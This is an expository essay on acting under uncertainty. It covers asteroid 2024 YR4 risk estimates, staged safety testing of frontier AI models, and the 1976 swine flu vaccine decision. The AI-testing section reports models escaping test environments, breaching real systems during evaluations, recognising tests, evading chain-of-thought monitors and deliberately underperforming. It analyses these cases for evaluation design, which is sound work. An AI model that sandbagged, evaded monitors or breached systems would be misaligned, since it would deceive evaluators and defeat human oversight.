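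A simplified version treats the possible positions as a bell curve along a line. Let σ be the curve's standard deviation, w the Earth's width and d the distance between the Earth and the middle of the curve. As long as w is small compared with σ, the impact probability is approximately

w/(σ√(2π)) × e^(−d²/(2σ²)).

As σ shrinks, the first factor grows and the second falls. Their product is largest when σ equals d. The table applies this to two invented asteroids, assuming that the curve is already centred in the right place and that the Earth is 12,800 kilometres wide.

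| σ in kilometres | Asteroid that will miss by 100,000 km | Asteroid that will hit |
|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| 200,000 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.1% | 5.1% |
| 50,000 | 1.4% | 10% |
| 25,000 | under 0.01% | 20% |

The asteroids look almost the same in the first two rows. An astronomer should expect the estimate to rise from 1% to 2% for either one, so the rise alone is little help in telling them apart. In mid-January 2025, Davide Farnocchia of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory simulated future observations of 2024 YR4 and found a 70% chance that the estimate would pass 1%, so officials knew beforehand that they might have to issue a warning.

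The 3.1% is the right figure to use in the cost–loss rule, without discounting, because it already allows for the roughly 97 cases in 100 in which the probability later falls to zero. Nobody should raise today's estimate because it will probably go up tomorrow, either. If the estimates are sound, today's value equals the average of tomorrow's possible values, weighted by how likely they are, so a likely small rise is balanced by a less likely but larger fall. For the same reason, an estimate of 1% should reach 10% in at most one case in ten. If a forecaster's estimates do so much more often, the early ones are too low.

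A rise is therefore unsurprising when the quantity is fixed, new evidence is narrowing its range, and the harmful values are a small part of that range. It is more worrying when it continues after the range is narrow, as in the right-hand column of the table, or when new measurements shift the middle of the range towards the harmful values. A rise may also come from bad data. Analysts excluded some observations of 2024 YR4 because the observers had used outdated star catalogues.

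The explanation fails if the danger itself can grow. When a half-trained AI model escapes from its test environment more often this week than last, the testers may have a more precise estimate, or further training may have changed the model. To find out which, they would have to retest a saved copy of last week's model.

### What another observation is worth

The value of information is the amount by which an observation reduces the average loss from the decision that follows it. It equals the average loss from the best choice available now minus the average loss from choosing after the result is known. The observation is worth making if this value exceeds the expense of making it plus any loss from waiting for the result.

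If asteroid 2024 YR4 had hit the Moon, it could have thrown up enough dust to expose satellites to years' worth of meteoroid impacts within a few days. Rivkin, de Wit and colleagues (2025) put the probability of a lunar impact at 4% in *Enabling early decision making for a possible lunar impact in 2032*, their request for Webb's 2026 observations. They gave the observations, two visits with about 5 hours of exposure each, an 80% chance of lowering that probability below 1% and a 5% chance of raising it above 30%.

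Suppose, for simplicity, that the probability would become 0% in 80% of cases, 10% in 15% of cases and 50% in 5% of cases, which averages 4%. Suppose also that satellite operators could spend $300 million on protection that would prevent $5 billion of damage (both amounts are invented). Protection is then worth buying if the probability is above 6%, because $300 million is 6% of $5 billion.

Without the observation, the operators should do nothing and accept an average loss of 4% of $5 billion, or $200 million. With it, they would buy the $300 million protection only in the 20% of cases where the probability had risen to 10% or 50%. In the other cases the probability would be zero. Their average cost would be 20% of $300 million, or $60 million, so the observation is worth $140 million.

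If protection cost $3 billion, the threshold would be 60%. The operators would then do nothing even at 50%, so the observation would be worth nothing to them, even if astronomers learned a lot from it. If protection cost only $10 million, they should buy it straight away at 4%. The observation could still save them the $10 million in 80% of cases, so it would be worth $8 million. An observation has value for a decision only if some possible result would change what people do.

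The value of Webb's observations also depends on what the operators would have learned without them. Ground telescopes will be able to see the asteroid again in 2028. If those telescopes would have settled the question equally well, but the delay had raised the price of protection from $300 million to $400 million, the operators' average cost would have been $80 million. Webb's earlier answer would then have been worth $20 million instead of $140 million.

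For similar reasons, NASA decided not to use its Lucy spacecraft. In February 2025 ESA asked whether Lucy, then on its way to asteroids near Jupiter's orbit, could photograph 2024 YR4. The images might have made the estimate of the asteroid's orbit ten times more precise. But the Lucy team saw significant risks and costs, and ground telescopes would probably provide the same improvement within a month, so NASA's planetary defence office made no formal request.

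### What made the case easy

Although the possible impact was almost eight years away, waiting a few more weeks for observations left less time to spare than that suggests. NASA engineers later worked out that a reconnaissance mission could in theory have reached the asteroid in February 2027, but only by launching in December 2025. Brent Barbee, who led the analysis, said that current technology did not allow so fast a response. If the asteroid had faded from view with a 10% chance of impact, the weeks spent waiting would have mattered more.

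Observing 2024 YR4 also took few resources, partly because the asteroid was large enough to stay visible. De Wit and colleagues considered an asteroid about 10 metres across on the same orbit. Ground-based telescopes would have lost sight of it at the beginning of February 2025, while its impact probability was still above 1%, and only Webb could have determined whether it would hit. The researchers expect more such cases as new survey telescopes find more small asteroids.

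Finally, an asteroid follows the same path whether or not anyone is watching, and the laws of its motion are well known. Three centres could therefore calculate the orbit independently and check one another's work, although their peak estimates of the impact probability ranged from 2.3% to 3.1%. An AI model may recognise a test and behave differently in it, so testers cannot assume that it will behave the same way elsewhere.

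## Testing AI models when a warning appears

A thorough study of an AI model can take experts weeks or months, and a developer may produce new versions faster than that. Developers therefore test in stages. They run quick automated tests on every important version and bring in specialists only when the results are worrying or unclear.

### Screens and expert trials

Suppose a developer produces 100 versions of a model a year, 5 of them dangerous. An automated screen costs $20,000 per version, and an expert trial, which we assume for simplicity never errs, costs $1 million. Giving every version an expert trial would cost $100 million. If the screen flags 95% of the dangerous versions and 20% of the harmless ones, and experts test only the flagged versions, they test about 24 and the total cost falls to about $26 million.

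The screen also misses one dangerous version every four years, so the developer saves about $300 million per missed version. Whether the saving justifies the risk depends on how much harm a missed version could do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a missed version had a 1-in-500 chance of causing $200 billion in damage, the average loss would be $400 million, which is more than the saving. In that case, the developer should make the screen more sensitive and accept more false alarms.

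Under OpenAI's framework, every covered model goes through automated tests before release, and OpenAI decides beforehand what score would suggest that the model has reached a dangerous level of capability. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can decide whether the model has reached that level or ask for a "deep dive". This may include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or tests by outside organisations. The testers use the best tools available and a variant of the model that hardly ever refuses a request, because a determined criminal would also try to get the most out of it. Even so, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

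The later tests can also need more compute. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi describes OpenAI's tests of whether a model can speed up AI research. The first stage includes finding out why past experiments failed. In the second, the model has to train a small language model faster, or improve an existing one within a fixed budget of time and compute.

A good screening test can show that a model is safely below a threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has crossed it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* makes this distinction, and the company has sometimes treated a threshold as crossed because it could not rule out that the model had crossed it.

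OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stressed that this assessment was preliminary. After gathering more evidence for 25 days, the company concluded on 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, that the model did meet the threshold. OpenAI had already tightened security around Astra when it issued the first warning, so the stricter precautions were in place throughout those 25 days.

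Staging saves resources only while the screen clears most versions. If it flagged every version in the example above, the developer would pay for 100 expert trials as well as the screens. Developers may be approaching the point where screens clear few versions. Anthropic (2026) judged in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Kumari reported in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that OpenAI also finds it harder to determine how capable a model is, partly because a model may beat humans at some tasks and be difficult to evaluate on others.

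### What starts each stage

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that company policies commonly call for testing models during training, before release and after release. The policies differ in what prompts a new round of tests.

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the usual trigger for testing a model is a planned release. OpenAI also tests when an AI agent substantially extends what models can do (even if only employees use it), when the ways people can use an existing model change in a major way, and when a small update brings an unexpectedly large jump in ability. It tests a partly trained model if its forecasts suggest that training itself could pose a severe risk. In August 2026, the company said it would revise the framework. By November, it required a safety review each time a model moved from research to use by employees, and another before public release, according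 to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

Those reviews are scheduled, but a warning may come at any time, so OpenAI also uses a second staged system, described in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word). They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the whole sequence of actions. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

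Anthropic relies more on a schedule. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, requires it to publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. It must also publish an additional analysis of a single model in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it finds that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks, either by acting against Anthropic's intentions in high-stakes settings or by automating research. Anthropic then has 30 days to publish.

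The 30 days begin only when Anthropic has made that finding, so a slow or mistaken first assessment will delay the analysis. The regular reports are only a partial safeguard, because they cover an internal model only if Anthropic considers it significantly riskier than earlier ones. Under the policy, such models include, at a minimum, any that do large-scale, fully autonomous research.

Anthropic's earlier trigger was more mechanical. From October 2024, it ran a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or after six months of other improvements. Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in training methods. The six-month interval was originally three months, but Anthropic lengthened it because frequent testing took time its teams could have used to improve the tests, and because they had once finished three days late. The policy, which Anthropic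 rewrote in February 2026, no longer contains this rule. The replacement can cover dangers that have little to do with compute, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether Anthropic should have started a new assessment.

Under the 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold set below the dangerous capability level. The gap should be wide enough that a model cannot reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests. The faster models improve, the wider the gap needs to be, so a gap that was adequate one year may be too narrow the next.

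OpenAI works with outside testers if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". Anthropic must obtain a full external review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information readers would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can also request such a review.

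### What a clean result proves

Suppose the developer from the earlier sections repairs its test environment, repeats the escape test 300 times and sees no escapes. If the true escape rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 1%. A higher escape rate would make the result less likely, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 1%.

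The bound for n runs is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The last column of the table shows the probability that a series of each length will miss a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs.

| Independent runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 failure |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 97% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 5% |
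| 30,000 | 0.01% | practically zero |

Making the bound on the escape rate ten times lower takes ten times as many runs. A single escape in 300 runs raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%, and the testers would need about 475 runs in total, with no second escape, to bring it back to 1%.

Whether a 0.1% failure rate is low enough depends on how much people will use the model. A company that runs 30,000 agents, each finishing one task a day, could see 30 failures a day at that rate.

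The time it takes to read test records also limits evaluation capacity. If each run of an agent leaves a record that takes 15 minutes to read, 3,000 records would occupy one person for almost 19 working weeks. A developer with enough chips can start 3,000 runs in an afternoon, but it needs software to read most of the records and people to check whether the software overlooks anything.

### Why agent runs are often not independent

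Testers are more likely to write 30 tasks and run each 100 times than to write 3,000 different tasks. If a task contains no opportunity to escape, all 100 runs will end without an escape, and the last 99 add almost no information. Runs may also share a faulty environment or a grading program that misses the same mistake every time. Agents that share files or a network can influence one another directly.

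A common way to approximate the number of independent runs is to divide the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ measures how similar results on the same task are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 100 runs on each of 30 tasks and a ρ of 0.2, the divisor is 20.8. The 3,000 runs are then equivalent to about 144 independent ones, and the upper bound is 2.1% instead of 0.1%. With a ρ of 1, they are equivalent to only 30, one for each task.

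Writing more tasks helps more than repeating the old ones. With 10 runs on each of 300 tasks and the same ρ, the 3,000 runs are worth about 1,070 independent runs, which gives a bound of 0.28%. But someone has to write the 270 extra tasks. The testers also can't measure ρ from a series without failures, since every result is the same, so they have to use a value from similar tests that had failures.

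Even 3,000 different tasks cover only situations the testers thought of. The bound applies to tasks like those in the test, and is weak evidence about what happens when a customer connects the model to equipment no tester has seen.

### Searching old test records

Developers can also look for evidence in their past tests. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation. Anthropic then reviewed about 141,000 of its own past evaluation runs. It found evidence that its models had also breached real systems during tests, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

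The risk signal in this case was an accident at another company. It was a good signal because the two companies test similar models in similar ways, so a failure at one makes the same failure at the other more likely. A search of old test records can also start quickly because the runs are already finished, and a model cannot change its behaviour in them.

Searching the records still takes capacity. One person would need nearly 12 working years to read all 141,000 at 10 minutes each, so a search of this size has to be largely automatic. Its value then depends on how well the software recognises a breach. If Anthropic had found no breaches and the runs had been independent, a perfect search would have put the upper bound on the breach rate at about 0.002%. If the software recognised only half of the breaches, the bound would be twice as high.

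Anthropic did find breaches, but the important result was that the tests themselves had caused some of the harm they were supposed to predict. A company should therefore check that its test environments are sealed before it responds to a warning by running many more tests, because the extra tests may otherwise increase the danger it is investigating.

### Outside testers

A developer has reasons to interpret its own results favorably, especially shortly before a release. Its internal evaluation capacity can also change. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

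The best-known outside testers are the nonprofit METR and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Other organisations specialise in testing for particular dangers. For the November 2026 release of GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio and Sequitur Research tested the model's biological abilities, and the UK institute and the company Irregular tested its hacking abilities.

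The testers' results did not agree. OpenAI's own tests for a "High" level of biological ability gave slightly lower scores than for the previous model, Sequitur found large improvements, and SecureBio's results were mixed. The UK institute placed the model among the best at hacking, but Irregular found no progress over the previous model. The tests may measure different skills. The disagreement is still useful, because a company with only one tester would have seen only one of these results and had no sign that another team might reach a different one.

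Outside evaluators have little capacity compared with what they have to check. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, has called for $84 million a year for CAISI. That would pay for less than three days of Anthropic's compute for training, research and internal use, at the early 2026 rate. A testing centre does not need compute on the same scale, but it competes with developers for the same few specialists.

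The number of suitable organisations is also limited. Anthropic wants reviewers with significant experience in testing for dangerous abilities, no financial interest in the company and no close personal ties to its staff. It also rules out teams that depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income. These conditions make a review more credible but exclude many of the people who know the models best. Anthropic notes that there are no well-established organisations for this work.

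Time also limits testing. Anthropic asks external reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a Risk Report, and METR's study of AI research at Anthropic took months. A team that needs three weeks per model can test at most 17 models a year if it does nothing else. Testing a model like Astra takes more preparation because outsiders need secure facilities to test its most dangerous skills safely. OpenAI promised its testing partners guidance and security measures for this purpose.

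Developers could shorten the lead time by giving testers access before any warning appears. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk have publicly supported the idea. An evaluator who already has a desk, a login and some knowledge of the systems could start on the day of the warning. But in September the companies had not yet agreed on the basic standards for these evaluations.

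### Several warnings at once

A developer with few testers may have to decide which of several warnings to investigate first. In *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) study a similar problem in missile defence. In each round, a commander divides a fixed number of interceptors among incoming missiles. Each interceptor has a certain chance of destroying its target, independently of the others, and the commander does not learn which missiles are left until the round ends. All missiles matter equally, and no new ones arrive. The commander may want to destroy them all as soon as possible, destroy them all by a deadline, or waste as few interceptors as possible.

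The model applies to testers if each interceptor stands for a team, each missile for a warning and each round for a week. With a single team, the order of work doesn't affect the total time, so resolving one warning before starting the next is no better or worse than alternating between them.

Two teams take longer to resolve two warnings if they both start on the same one than if they split up. Suppose each team has a 50% chance per week of resolving the warning it works on. If both teams work on one warning until it is resolved and then move to the other, they need 2.67 weeks on average. If each team starts on a different warning and the first to finish joins the other, they need 2.22 weeks on average. The difference arises because two teams on the same warning may both find the answer in the same week, which wastes one team's effort.

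The best way to divide the teams also depends on how much time is left. In the next table, a developer has four teams to work on two warnings, one hard and one easy. Each team has a 20% chance of resolving the hard warning in a week of work on it, and a 60% chance for the easy one. The table shows the chance of resolving both by the deadline, assuming that the developer divides the teams in the best way in any later weeks.

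| Teams on the hard warning in the first week | One week left | Two weeks left |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 71% |
| 3 | 29% | 73% |
| 4 | 0% | 70% |

Putting all four teams on one warning guarantees failure if only one week is left. With two weeks left, starting them all on the harder warning is almost as good as the best division, because the easier one can probably wait. Chen and colleagues prove that, for two threats, the best first allocation puts more resources on the harder one when the deadline is further away.

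They also find that dividing capacity evenly works surprisingly well. It is the best policy when all threats are equally difficult, or when there are only two interceptors per round. If the number of interceptors grows at least in proportion to the number of threats, an even division takes, on average, at most a fixed number of rounds more than the best policy. This is reassuring for a developer in the first days after several warnings, when it has little idea which will be hard to resolve.

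Real warnings are rarely equally important. Suppose resolving warning A would prevent an average loss of $100 million, resolving warning B would prevent $40 million, and each team has a 50% chance of resolving the warning it works on. The first team on A is worth $50 million, and the second adds $25 million because it matters only if the first fails. A third team would add $12.5 million on A but $20 million on B, so a developer with three teams should put two on A and one on B.

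Testers are also less interchangeable than interceptors, since a biologist can't take over an investigation of a network breach. Two teams that use the same method tend to fail together, so a second team helps less than it would in the interceptor model. And testers may close a real warning by mistake, whereas a commander can see that a missile is gone.

### When the model recognises the test

More runs reduce the error that comes from chance. They don't help if the model behaves differently because it has recognised the test.

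OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, which had already shown many. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down before it answers. OpenAI had found that when researchers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being caught. Thezvi suspects that something similar explains GPT-6.2 Astra's weak results in biology. This is a guess, and the outside testers' conflicting results could have more ordinary causes, but the scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

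Repeated tests are much less informative if a dangerous model may recognise them and behave well. Suppose the developer puts the chance that its model is dangerous at 7.5%, and a dangerous model would fail in 1% of runs. After 300 clean, independent runs, the probability drops to 0.4%. But if a dangerous model has an 80% chance of recognising the tests and behaving well in all of them, the probability stays above 6%, whether the developer makes 300 runs or 3 million. In the earlier example, spending $10 million on the most useful tests was worthwhile when the probability of danger was above 5%. More runs of the same kind could not bring the probability below that threshold, so they could not change the decision.

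OpenAI's framework gives testers two ways to handle deliberate underperformance. They can find a test that overcomes it, or they can assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. The second is always possible, but it will often put the model above the threshold, and the company then has to act as if the danger were real. Developers can also watch the model in ordinary work, where there are fewer signs of a test. This provides better evidence of how the model usually behaves, but it exposes the company to whatever the model does in the meantime.

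METR faced these limits in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026. The review examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. The main reason becomes weaker as models become more capable, and the review came out about three months after the date it assessed.

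METR judged Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some of its doubts came from examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which suggested that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence implied. A reader without METR's access would have had a more favourable impression, and rerunning the same tests would not have corrected it.

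## Acting now or waiting: influenza vaccine in 1976 and 2009

A vaccine plant can make only one product at a time, so a manufacturer can't start making vaccine for a new influenza strain on a small scale while routine production continues. Rockman, Laurie and Barr (2020) explain in *Pandemic Influenza Vaccines* that most plants make seasonal vaccine almost all year round. Switching to a new strain, which may never cause a pandemic, therefore displaces seasonal vaccine. A manufacturer that switches too early may leave people unprotected against seasonal influenza, but if it waits too long, many people will already have been ill by the time the pandemic vaccine arrives.

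### What a switch produces

A dose of seasonal vaccine contains antigen, the viral protein that the immune system learns to recognise, from three or four strains. A pandemic vaccine needs antigen from only one, so a plant that switches can make three or four times as many doses. Sparrow, Wood and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Global production capacity of seasonal and pandemic influenza vaccines in 2019* that the world could make 1.48 billion seasonal doses a year or, at best, 8.31 billion pandemic doses. The increase is more than fourfold partly because some manufacturers could add an adjuvant, a substance that strengthens the immune response and halves the antigen needed. If the new strain required twice as much antigen per dose, the total would fall to 4.15 billion.

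Capacity has hardly changed since. Taaffe, Goldin and colleagues, in *Global production capacity of seasonal and pandemic influenza vaccines in 2023*, estimate it at 1.53 billion seasonal doses or between 4.13 and 8.26 billion pandemic doses a year. At those rates, switching production to pandemic vaccine for a week loses at most 29 million seasonal doses and yields between 79 and 159 million pandemic doses. The loss is usually smaller because plants seldom run at full capacity. IFPMA, an industry federation, counted 679 million seasonal doses distributed in 2023.

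Sparrow and colleagues estimate that the first usable doses of the most common type of vaccine arrive 23 to 24 weeks after the strain is chosen. Specialised laboratories first have to turn the wild virus into a safe one that grows well, usually in hens' eggs. Manufacturers then test how much antigen it yields and run clinical trials to find the right dose. Meanwhile, other laboratories spend two to three months preparing the reagents used to measure a batch's strength. Regulators also have to approve the vaccine. A delay in one step can hold up the rest.

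Both capacity estimates make the optimistic assumption that no manufacturer is making seasonal vaccine when the alarm comes. Thirteen manufacturers supply both the northern and southern hemispheres and have little time between campaigns, and only 44% of manufacturers have a procedure for obtaining eggs or other supplies out of season.

### Fort Dix

In February 1976, laboratory staff at the US Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified an unusual influenza virus in samples from recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. It resembled the virus of the 1918 pandemic, which killed up to 50 million people. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) reports that blood tests showed the virus had passed from person to person and infected more than 200 recruits. Sencer directed the CDC at the time, and he and Millar defend much of what it did.

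The signal was mixed. People under 50 had no antibodies to the virus, so a pandemic could have spread widely. But investigators found no cases in the towns around the base, and the then director of a US research institute recalls in *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* that most of the infections were mild.

The timing forced a quick decision. Manufacturers had just finished the vaccine for the following winter and would normally now slaughter the roosters that fertilised the eggs, after which they could not resume production for several months. If they kept the birds, they could make a vaccine before the next influenza season, which nobody had managed on a large scale in earlier pandemics. Switching in March 1976 would also displace very little routine work, because the seasonal vaccine was already finished.

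On 13 March, Sencer presented four options to the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare. The government could leave vaccination to the market, buy vaccine only for groups it already looked after (such as soldiers and Medicare patients), run a purely federal programme, or buy enough for everyone and have the states and private doctors give it. Sencer recommended the last. President Gerald Ford announced the plan later that month, after meeting a large group of scientists, and Congress provided $137 million.

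Several of the plan's assumptions soon proved wrong. In trials, one dose did not protect children. Manufacturers refused to release the vaccine unless the government covered them against claims for side effects, and the government agreed. Vaccination began in the autumn and, by Sencer and Millar's count, reached about 45 million people in ten weeks, out of a population of over 200 million. Other accounts put the number vaccinated at 40 or 43 million.

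Doctors then began to report that some vaccinated people had developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyse and occasionally kill. Early data suggested that the syndrome was about seven times as common among vaccinated people as among the unvaccinated, according to *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*. On 16 December, federal officials stopped the programme. By then no swine influenza had appeared outside Fort Dix, so the vaccine had no visible benefit to outweigh even a small risk.

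The halt also applied to ordinary influenza vaccine. For people at high risk, the government had asked manufacturers to make one vaccine against both swine influenza and A/Victoria, the strain then circulating. A new secretary, Joseph Califano, allowed vaccination of high-risk groups against A/Victoria alone to resume on 7 February 1977, in midwinter and more than seven weeks after the halt. He also dismissed Sencer.

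### Making the vaccine and using it

Califano's department published a study by Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), *The Swine Flu Affair*. Their main criticism, in the chapter *Reflections*, is that Sencer tied two decisions to one deadline. The government had to decide whether to make vaccine within about two weeks because of the egg supply, but the decision to vaccinate the whole population could have waited. Presenting the two together gave Sencer a tactical advantage, but it left everyone from himself to the president only two weeks to think about mass vaccination.

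Fineberg made the same point in *Swine flu of 1976* (2009), an interview published in the Bulletin of the World Health Organization during that year's pandemic. He said Ford's government had decided "in one fell swoop" to develop the vaccine, produce it, test it and give it to everybody. In his view, it could have developed the vaccine while leaving open whether to vaccinate, how widely, and who should come first.

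The plan also set no point at which officials would reconsider it. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, recommended in 1977 that the department set such points whenever it has to decide on very limited scientific data. Sencer replied that officials had in effect reviewed the programme three times, in June, July and December. Neustadt and Fineberg think only the December review was perhaps adequate. Reviewers needed a list of the plan's assumptions to check against the facts, but nobody had written one in March. It would have included one dose per person, no need for a liability law, and three months to finish the vaccinations. With such a list, officials could have seen by July how many assumptions had already failed.

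Officials also had not given a number for the chance of a pandemic. Sencer's superiors heard that there was a "strong possibility" of one, and he and his colleague Theodore Cooper, the Assistant Secretary for Health, were proud of refusing to be more exact. Because nobody had stated a probability, there was no figure to lower as months passed without a new case. In the summer Ford heard, as he had in the spring, that a pandemic was possible, and he had no grounds for changing course. Fineberg observed in 2009 that an event is still "possible" after its chance has dropped from 1 in 10 to 1 in a million.

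Reuel Stallones, one of the scientists who advised the government, described the logic of the March meeting as a table with four cells. There could be a pandemic or not, and a programme or not, and only a pandemic without a programme counted as a failure. This leaves out the possibility that an unnecessary programme does harm. In terms of the cost–loss rule, the advisers set the cost of acting at zero, so any chance of a pandemic, however small, was enough to justify a programme.

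Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that when experts dislike giving probabilities, the decision-maker should at least ask them, "Which evidence would make us alter course to what?" They also suggest that Sencer could have prepared everything but made mass vaccination depend on an automatic trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Some state officials who had doubted the programme claimed afterwards that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months if the virus had reappeared.

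Sencer and Millar, writing 30 years later, concede that the decision to begin vaccinating deserves serious debate. But they recall that it seemed right because officials feared that if they waited until the virus had clearly spread to other groups, it would move faster than any vaccination campaign. In *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, Edwin Kilbourne, the virologist who prepared the vaccine strain, defends immediate vaccination over stockpiling as the best use of the available science.

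This objection has some force. At the pace of autumn 1976, vaccinating 200 million people would have taken about 44 weeks, so stockpiled doses would have protected few people in the first months of a pandemic. Vaccination would surely have gone faster if people had been dying of influenza, but the two-month claim has never been tested. A reasonable compromise would have been to set a low trigger, and to train the vaccinators and decide who would receive the first doses in advance.

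Waiting also doesn't reveal a vaccine's rare reactions. One of Kilbourne's vaccine strains went into a clinical trial with 3,000 people. Even if none of them had developed a serious reaction, the true rate could still have been as high as 1 in 1,000, which would mean 45,000 cases among 45 million people. As Sencer and Millar point out, rare reactions become visible only when very large numbers of people receive a vaccine. Officials therefore have to start vaccinating to learn about them, and they can do so with the least harm if they begin with the people who would benefit most and pause to look at the results. If they had stockpiled the vaccine until a second outbreak, they still would not have known whether it could cause Guillain–Barré syndrome when they needed to vaccinate people quickly.

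### What the chance to wait is worth

The cost–loss rule compares acting with not acting, but in March 1976 it was also possible to decide later. Economists have worked out how to value that choice. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that it can be better to postpone an irreversible project, such as building on wild land, even when its expected benefits exceed its costs. If people may learn more about the land's value, keeping it wild lets them decide later, while building on it removes that choice. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. A firm that can postpone an investment holds something like a financial option, which it gives up when it invests. The option's value is therefore part of the cost of acting now.

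Suppose switching to pandemic vaccine has an unrecoverable cost of 10, in any unit, and the probability of a pandemic is p. If a pandemic is coming, starting the switch now prevents a loss of 100. In a month everyone will know whether one is coming, but starting then prevents a loss of only 60.

Switching now is worth 100p − 10 on average. A manufacturer that waits switches only if the danger is real, and then gains 60 − 10 = 50, so waiting is worth 50p. The two are equal at p = 20%. Below that, waiting is better, even when p is above 10% and switching now would be better than never switching.

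At a probability of 15%, for example, the cost–loss rule favours switching now, which is worth 5, but waiting is worth 7.5, so the option to wait adds 2.5. At 30%, switching now is worth 20 and waiting only 15, so the option to wait adds nothing.

The 20% threshold comes from weighing two possible regrets. By waiting, the manufacturer saves the 10 if there is no pandemic, and loses 40 of protection if there is one. Waiting is better when 10 × (1 − p) is greater than 40p. More generally, let C be the cost of the switch and D the protection lost through delay. As long as a late switch is still worth making, the manufacturer should wait when

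p < C/(C + D).

If the delay reduces protection by only 10, the threshold rises to 50%. If it reduces protection by 90, a late switch prevents no more loss than it costs, and the threshold is 10%, the same as under the cost–loss rule.

The result depends heavily on the cost being irreversible. If the manufacturer could recover half of the 10 by switching back when no pandemic came, switching now would be worth 95p − 5, and waiting would be better only if p were below about 11%. The result depends just as much on what people learn while waiting. If they had only an even chance of knowing after a month whether a pandemic was coming, the threshold would be about 13% instead of 20%. If they could learn nothing new, waiting would only reduce protection.

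Irreversibility is also not a general reason to do nothing, because in this example both the switching cost and the loss of 40 that a late start fails to prevent are irreversible. People who cite option value to justify delay often count only the switching cost, while those who call for precaution count only the loss from starting late.

Separating preparation from use makes a better plan possible. The manufacturer makes the vaccine now, and officials decide in a month whether to use it. Suppose that 6 of the 10 is for making the vaccine and 4 is for giving it, including the harm from side effects. Because production is already under way when officials decide, the doses prevent a loss of 95 if the pandemic comes. The plan has a certain loss of 6 and a gain of 95 − 4 = 91 with probability p, so its expected value is 91p − 6.

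| Probability of a pandemic | Make and use now | Wait a month with everything | Make now, decide on use later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −5 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| 10% | 0 | 5 | 3.1 |
| 15% | 5 | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| 20% | 10 | 10 | 12.2 |
| 30% | 20 | 15 | 21.3 |
| 50% | 40 | 25 | 39.5 |

Making the vaccine but postponing the decision to use it is the best plan between about 15% and 44%. Governments did this on a large scale when they ordered COVID-19 vaccines before the trials ended.

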